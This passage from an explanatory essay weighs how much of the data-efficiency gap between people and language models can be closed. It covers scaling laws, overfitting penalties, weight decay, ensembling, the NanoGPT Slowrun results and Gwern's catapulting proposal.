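4. They trained the resulting network on 100 million tokens of new text, roughly a ten-year-old's share.

The network with inherited wiring predicted text better than an ordinary network with all its connections, and much better than one with equally sparse random wiring. A larger version, cut from 417 million weights to 109 million, did about as well after 100 million tokens as the ordinary 124-million-weight network did after 4 billion. It used one-fortieth as much text in the second stage of training, although its wiring came from the larger collection of text.

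The result shows that a pattern of connections without exact strengths can pass on useful knowledge. But specifying which connections survive, and the sign of each one, takes about 4 bits per surviving connection. The genome has about 0.00004 bits for each synapse in the neocortex, 100,000 times less. Evolution would have to pass on such knowledge through general rules, which the experiment didn't test.

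The genome could also encode what a brain tries to achieve. Hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people take little space to specify, and they direct a child's attention for years. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued that such drives explain much of how efficiently people learn. Experiments with video games support the idea. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points, and programs that learn only from the score make almost no progress. Programs with an added reward for reaching unfamiliar situations do far better, and one, Agent57, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set.

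Patel accepts something close to this. He doesn't think people inherit knowledge on the scale of a model's parameters, but he thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for the learning process. The genome is too small to encode the brain's synaptic strengths, but we can't infer from its size how much less data people need because of the learning rules and drives they inherit.

### Three views of the remaining gap

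Patel, Byrnes and *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* agree that people still learn more from less data in some respects. They disagree about how much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and whether today's methods can close the rest.

The post argues that most of the gap disappears once people and models start with comparable knowledge. Developers have had little reason to economize on data because new text has been cheap, but the post expects known methods to close most of the remaining gap by using more computation. For example, training a model on the same text four times improves it almost as much as training it once on four times as much text. In one experiment, researchers had a model write new documents based on pairs of related ones in its training text. Adding these to the training text gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much real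 text would have brought.

The most important missing method, on this view, is *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and then practises in the situations it predicts. One such program, EfficientZero V2, played 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours each and beat the human score on 15. It failed badly at games that require long exploration, such as *Private Eye*, where it scored 100 points and people score about 70,000.

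Byrnes thinks mental practice should count when measuring how much experience a learner has used. His example is AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing itself. If it had needed only 100 of its 40 million games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, he would still want to know about the 40 million. People who play chess in their heads or go over a memory stop paying attention to their surroundings, so he thinks mental practice mostly replaces other experience instead of adding to it, and a person's waking hours limit the total.

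He also rejects the claim that comparing human drivers with self-driving cars is simply unfair. He grants that a teenager's 30 hours of lessons follow years of other experience, but says nobody has a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, someone would have used it, because that would be far easier than what the self-driving car companies have done. He concludes that the brain uses a kind of algorithm that AI researchers haven't found, and that a much better algorithm might train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card.

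The post's author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a good model of the world. But he gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. The enlarged system would need over a thousand times more memory than the computer in a Tesla has. Even if he is right, it would need hundreds of times more practice than the 30 hours a teenager gets. He also thinks that training a human-level AI would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer card can supply.

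Patel is closer to Byrnes on the science. He thinks neither evolution nor the senses can account for the difference, and that people learn in a way that today's models don't. Unlike Byrnes, he mainly emphasizes how much it takes to teach a model each additional skill. He also thinks companies can tolerate the inefficiency, because they train a model once and then use it in billions of conversations.

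The BabyLM results are consistent with both views. Models trained on only as many words as a child encounters do worse than children, as Patel and Byrnes would expect. But these models also lack a child's senses, drives and inherited wiring, which the post gives as the reason for the gap. Byrnes's imagined experiment, a childhood of varied experience followed by 30 hours of lessons, would distinguish the two views more clearly. He considers it significant that nobody has managed it. According to the post, the obstacle may be the amount of computing it would take.

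## Training experiments on model size and data

If spare connections let a brain learn from few words, a language model with spare parameters should also need fewer words. Researchers can test this by varying a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. They summarize the results in *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and training computation.

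### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with a short formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. People call this formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built by following it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. For example, both "tea" and "coffee" could follow "She ordered a cup of". The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text.

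Hoffmann's team estimated a at about 0.34 and b at about 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the second term by 21 percent, and doubling the training text cuts the third by 18 percent.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. The lowest loss comes from roughly 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla ratio. For 30 trillion tokens, that means a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a person, who has about 100 trillion synapses and encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood, or 500,000 synapses per token. For 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla ratio would give a model with 10 million parameters, and the brain has ten million times as many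 synapses as that.

The ratio is the best choice for a company with plenty of text and limited computation. A child has many synapses but limited text, so a different ratio doesn't mean the brain is badly designed.

### How much data unlimited size would save

Patel's objection that even unlimited size would cut the data a model needs only about tenfold rests on this law. Dwarkesh Podcast gives only the result, but the steps are short:

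1. At the best ratio, making the model 1 percent larger and the text 1 percent shorter leaves the loss unchanged. This requires a × A/Nᵃ to equal b × B/Dᵇ.
2. The size term is therefore b/a, or 0.28/0.34 = 0.82, times the data term. If the data term is 1 unit, the two add up to 1.82.
3. In an infinitely large model the size term disappears, which leaves only the data term of 1.
4. The data term can now rise to 1.82 before the loss is back where it started. Because this term varies as 1/D^0.28, the text can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

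The general formula for the saving is (1 + b/a)^(1/b). In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to the original data and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the saving to about 7.

Finite increases in size save less text. With Hoffmann's exponents, a model ten times larger than the compute-optimal size needs 3.7 times less text to reach the same loss, and one a hundred times larger needs 6 times less. Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so matching the brain's 100 trillion would take a twentyfold increase and cut the text needed by a factor of 4.5. He estimates that models need thousands to millions of times more data than people, and so concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

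The algebra is correct, but it applies the law far outside the conditions in which Hoffmann's team tested it. Their models trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so even their largest model, trained on the least text, would have had only about three parameters per token.

Researchers have also had to replace such a law before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted one that favoured much larger models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it implied that developers should increase a model's size in proportion to C^0.73 and its training text in proportion to C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation. OpenAI based GPT-3 on this advice. With a thousand times more computation, a developer following it would make the model 155 times larger and use only 6.5 times more text. At a constant 20 tokens per parameter, the developer would increase both about 32 times.

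*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) identifies three ways the Chinchilla law fails when text is scarce. The loss it predicts grows without limit as the amount of text shrinks, although no sensible model does worse than one that has learned nothing. It does not account for *overfitting*, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. It also counts a token read ten times as ten different tokens. All three matter for a network as large as the brain trained on as little text as a child gets.

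### Reading the same text again

A large model with little text has to read it more than once to learn much from it. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla law to this case by giving repeated text a declining value. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of extra passes, the text is worth as much as

U × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

fresh tokens, where R* is a fitted constant. If R* were 15, reading the text four times would be worth 3.7 times as much fresh text, and no amount of rereading would be worth more than 16 times as much. But this formula implies that another pass never does harm, and in practice it can.

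Lovelace and colleagues measured the harm. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 passes. They kept the Chinchilla law's three terms, counted repeated tokens as fresh, and added a penalty for overfitting:

P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty increases with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. This simplest version predicted the losses much better than the 2023 formula, and a version with four constants fitted them almost perfectly.

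They then tested the new law by training two models, each on 500 million different tokens with 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. According to the Chinchilla law, the best model would have 700 million parameters and make ten passes over the text. According to the new law, it would have 2.2 billion parameters and make three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The larger model had more than twice as many parameters as any they had used to fit the law, and about 90 times as many per token as the Chinchilla ratio. Larger models can therefore learn more from scarce text, even with the same amount of computation.

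### Weight decay at 200 million tokens

In *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens of web text, the number in Patel's estimate for a person, with no limit on computation.

Making the model larger with the usual training settings helped little. Even with the best number of passes over the data for each size, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

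The fix was stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With the common setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, each step shrinks a parameter by 0.01 percent, so one that training never reinforces halves in about 6,900 steps. The best setting for the largest models was 3.2, which halves the same parameter in about 220 steps at the same learning rate. Grammatical patterns that appear in every paragraph survive because training keeps reinforcing them, while the exact wording of a single web page fades.

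With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, larger models did better throughout the tested range. The loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's 0.34, so enlarging the model helps faster. A tenfold increase removes about 90 percent of the error due to size, compared with 54 percent under the Chinchilla law.

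The formula also implies that this benefit soon becomes negligible. At 100 billion parameters, the loss would be 0.0005 above the floor of 3.43, so a model as large as the brain would do almost no better than one a thousand times smaller. This is a stronger argument than Patel's against the importance of size, since the models trained repeatedly on little text. But it rests on four model sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the brain has about 70,000 times as many connections as the largest model has parameters.

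Kim and colleagues measured data efficiency by how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match their 1.4-billion-parameter model. They extrapolated a factor of 2.29 for a single model of infinite size.

### Averaging several models

The larger gains came from *ensembling*. Kim and colleagues trained several models of the same size, each with different random starting values and a different text order, and averaged their outputs. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models, with 900 million parameters in total, had a lower loss than the 3.43 they predicted for a single model of any size.

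Averaging models helps partly because each model's predictions contain errors that depend on its random start, and averaging K models divides the variance of independent errors by K. The excess loss in the experiments fell at close to this rate. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang and Miao (2026) show mathematically for a simplified network that this variance causes the rise in loss late in training, so an ensemble can keep learning for longer. In their language-model experiments, ensembles could also beat a single wider or deeper model that used the same computation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that disagreement between members accounts for a growing share of the avoidable loss as models get larger. Its fitted laws imply that, beyond some size, training more models is better than training a larger one.

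Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each were 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe. The paper's main result, 5.17 times, is an extrapolation to an infinite number of infinitely large models, with a loss of 3.17 compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe.

Kim and colleagues also showed that a learner doesn't have to keep all the parameters it used. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the real and the new text. With an eighth of the parameters, the single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement, so the extra parameters had mostly helped with learning.

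Ensembles are also an awkward analogy for the brain's size. An ensemble with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be a very different kind of network, because its members don't exchange signals while they learn, as the brain's areas constantly do. Nobody has shown that the brain averages the predictions of separate learners.

### A hundred million tokens

Q Labs, an AI research company, runs a challenge called NanoGPT Slowrun, in which entrants train models on 100 million tokens with few limits on computation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble of ten models, with 18 billion parameters in total, performed as well as a standard model would after training on a billion tokens. The ensemble used a tenth of the data and had 180 parameters per training token.

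Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reduced the computation needed to train the ensemble. They saved many versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter model during the same run instead of training each model from scratch. They raised the learning rate to push the model away from its current settings, lowered it to let the model settle, saved a snapshot and repeated the cycle. They also trained each new snapshot to imitate the predictions of the one before. They then used a small set of text that none of the snapshots had trained on to set each snapshot's weight in the average.

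With 256 passes over the text, q0 was about 12 times as data-efficient as the challenge's standard model, compared with about 10 times for an ensemble of eight separately trained models. With 960 passes, q0 was 12.9 times as data-efficient. Nearly four times as much computation improved its data efficiency by less than a tenth, which suggests that this method is close to its limit at this model size.

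The gains carried over to multiple-choice tests, but the models were still weak. After 960 passes over 100 million tokens of text, the ensemble answered 49 percent of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a grade-school science test that mostly offers four choices. The BabyLM organizers use 100 million words as a round figure for the language a 13-year-old has encountered. The comparison is rough because the text did not contain a 13-year-old's science lessons, but a 13-year-old who had attended school would probably do better.

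The model also needed far more repetition than people get. It made 960 passes over 100 million tokens, or 96 billion tokens in total, which would take a person about 900 years to read at 200 tokens a minute. The brain replays some experiences, but not fast enough to repeat everything it hears hundreds of times.

### Extrapolating to a quadrillion parameters

A 2026 paper led by Ethan Baron combines these results in a law, which Vegesna and colleagues describe. The law keeps Lovelace's penalty for overfitting, subtracts a term for the benefit of ensembling, and uses separate formulas to adjust weight decay and learning rate for the model size, the amount of text and the number of passes.

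Lovelace and colleagues held weight decay fixed when they fitted their law, and under that law the best choice at high computation was a larger model trained for fewer passes. Under Baron's law, which allows for adjusting weight decay, the best model size and the best number of passes both increase with computation, even though the text stays the same. Part of the apparent limit on model size therefore came from training large models with settings suited to small ones.

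The researchers tested their settings with 16 times as much computation as they had used to fit them, and the loss was within 0.01 of the best they could find. They also extrapolated the law to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, where it gives an optimal ensemble of about 1.75 quadrillion parameters, or 350 per token. That is about 7,000 times the Chinchilla size of 250 billion parameters, and nobody has trained anything near that size on so little text. Some of the runs used to fit the law had 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth as many, and 10²⁹ operations is over a thousand times what Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 Claude models.

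Vegesna and colleagues suggest that models trained on 30 trillion tokens should have quintillions of parameters, to match the brain's ratio of synapses to tokens. At 500,000 parameters per token, such a model would have 15 quintillion parameters, 150,000 times as many as a brain has synapses. But the brain's ratio is high partly because a brain gets so few words, so it is weak evidence about the best size for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens.

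### Tenfold against a thousandfold

The table lists the gains by how well the experiments support them. Kim and colleagues measure savings against a standard recipe that already repeats the text, while the Slowrun figures use the challenge's standard model as the baseline, so part of the difference between 5 and 10 may come from the different baselines.

| Learner | Text | Parameters per token | Data saving | Basis |
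|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large model, by the Chinchilla law | any amount | unlimited | 8.5 times | calculated from a fitted law |
| One model, Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | 7 | 2.09 times | measured |
| Five models, Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | 35 | 3.75 times | measured |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models, Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | unlimited | 5.17 times | extrapolated |
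| Ten models, Q Labs | 100 million tokens | 180 | about 10 times | measured |
| Snapshots after 960 passes, Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 18 in each snapshot | about 12.9 times | measured |
| A person, by Dwarkesh Podcast's estimate | 200 million tokens | 500,000 | thousands to millions of times | estimated |

A 12.9-fold saving would reduce a thousandfold gap between people and models to about 80-fold, and a millionfold gap to about 80,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that closes about two-fifths of the smaller gap and a fifth of the larger one.

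The gap looks harder to close when it is expressed as loss. Kim and colleagues found that as the amount of text (D) grows, the loss falls towards a floor of about 1.9, and the part above the floor shrinks roughly as 1/D^0.235. The standard recipe has a loss of 3.75 at 200 million tokens, which is 1.85 above the floor. With a thousand times more text, the 1.85 would shrink to about 0.36, giving a loss of about 2.3. A learner a thousand times as data-efficient would have to reach that loss from 200 million tokens. The best loss that Kim and colleagues extrapolated, for infinitely many infinitely large models, was 3.17.

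People probably couldn't reach 2.3 either. Much of what a model learns from the next 200 billion tokens is names, dates and phrases that nobody could guess from the first 200 million. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. So people's advantage must be in something else, such as applying a rule to an unfamiliar case after a few examples. A tenfold saving in text at equal loss may be worth more or less than tenfold on that kind of task, so it can't simply be subtracted from Patel's gap.

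Other improvements might add to the tenfold gain. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports that hiding random words in the input during part of training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, even when strong weight decay was already in use. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which repeated training on filtered text beat training on a collection that included the same text and was ten times larger. Multiplying all these gains would give a factor of well over a hundred, but they overlap, because the experiment with filtered text also relied on repetition and tuned weight decay. No one has measured the combined gain.

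### Gwern's proposal

The writer Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that these experiments have barely entered the range where size would matter most. He thinks a language model as heavily overparameterized as the brain would generalize like a person if trained in the right way on little text.

The idea builds on *grokking*, an effect that researchers first saw in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network quickly memorizes its training problems but gets nearly all new ones wrong. If training continues long enough, especially with weight decay, it sometimes begins to solve new problems too. Gwern's explanation is that the memorizing solution works only with precise parameter settings, while a general rule works over a wider range. Weight decay and random changes eventually push the network out of the narrow region, and it tends to stay in the wide one.

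He thinks that a very large network has more routes between such regions, and that repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate could "catapult" the network along them. He proposes training a network with over 10 trillion parameters, and possibly over 100 trillion, on about 100 million highly varied words. The network would forget most details of the text and do badly on tests of facts. It would also look like a failure for much of its training, and he gives this as one reason companies might have missed the effect.

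In support, Gwern points to people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek, who memorized the books people read to him as a toddler, could not explain many common proverbs. Gwern sees such people as learners who stay closer to the memorizing stage. The evidence is weak because there are few well-described cases, and many of those people had brain injuries or other disorders that could have affected their reasoning directly.

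The Slowrun results partly support the proposal. They come from heavily regularized models far larger than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, and q0 found that a cyclic learning rate helps. But the gains came from averaging many snapshots, and they shrank as training went on. The reported losses show no sudden improvement like grokking's. In Kim's experiments, well-chosen weight decay lowered the loss smoothly as models grew, so gains of this size don't require a model to memorize first and generalize later.

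Gwern responds that average loss is the wrong measure, because most text is easy to predict and a better general rule would show up mainly in rare, hard cases. He suggests training on arithmetic and testing only on the hardest 0.1 percent of problems, to see whether error on those problems falls faster with model size than it does under ordinary training. This is a reasonable test, but until someone runs it, most of the evidence that could count against his proposal can be dismissed.

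Size might also help a brain less than it helps a computer, because too many drifting synapses can make learning worse. Gwern himself raises another difficulty, that larger models learn more from each example, yet large-brained animals tend to have long childhoods. He suggests that catapulting takes many sequential steps, so extra size wouldn't speed it up.

Computation is not the main obstacle to a direct test. By the 6ND formula, one pass over 200 million tokens with a 100-trillion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of 10²⁶. Even a hundred passes would take only about an eighth of 10²⁶. The parameters would fill 200 terabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs several times more memory than that. Finding settings that work would probably take more resources than a single training run, since each failed attempt would mean training another model of that size.
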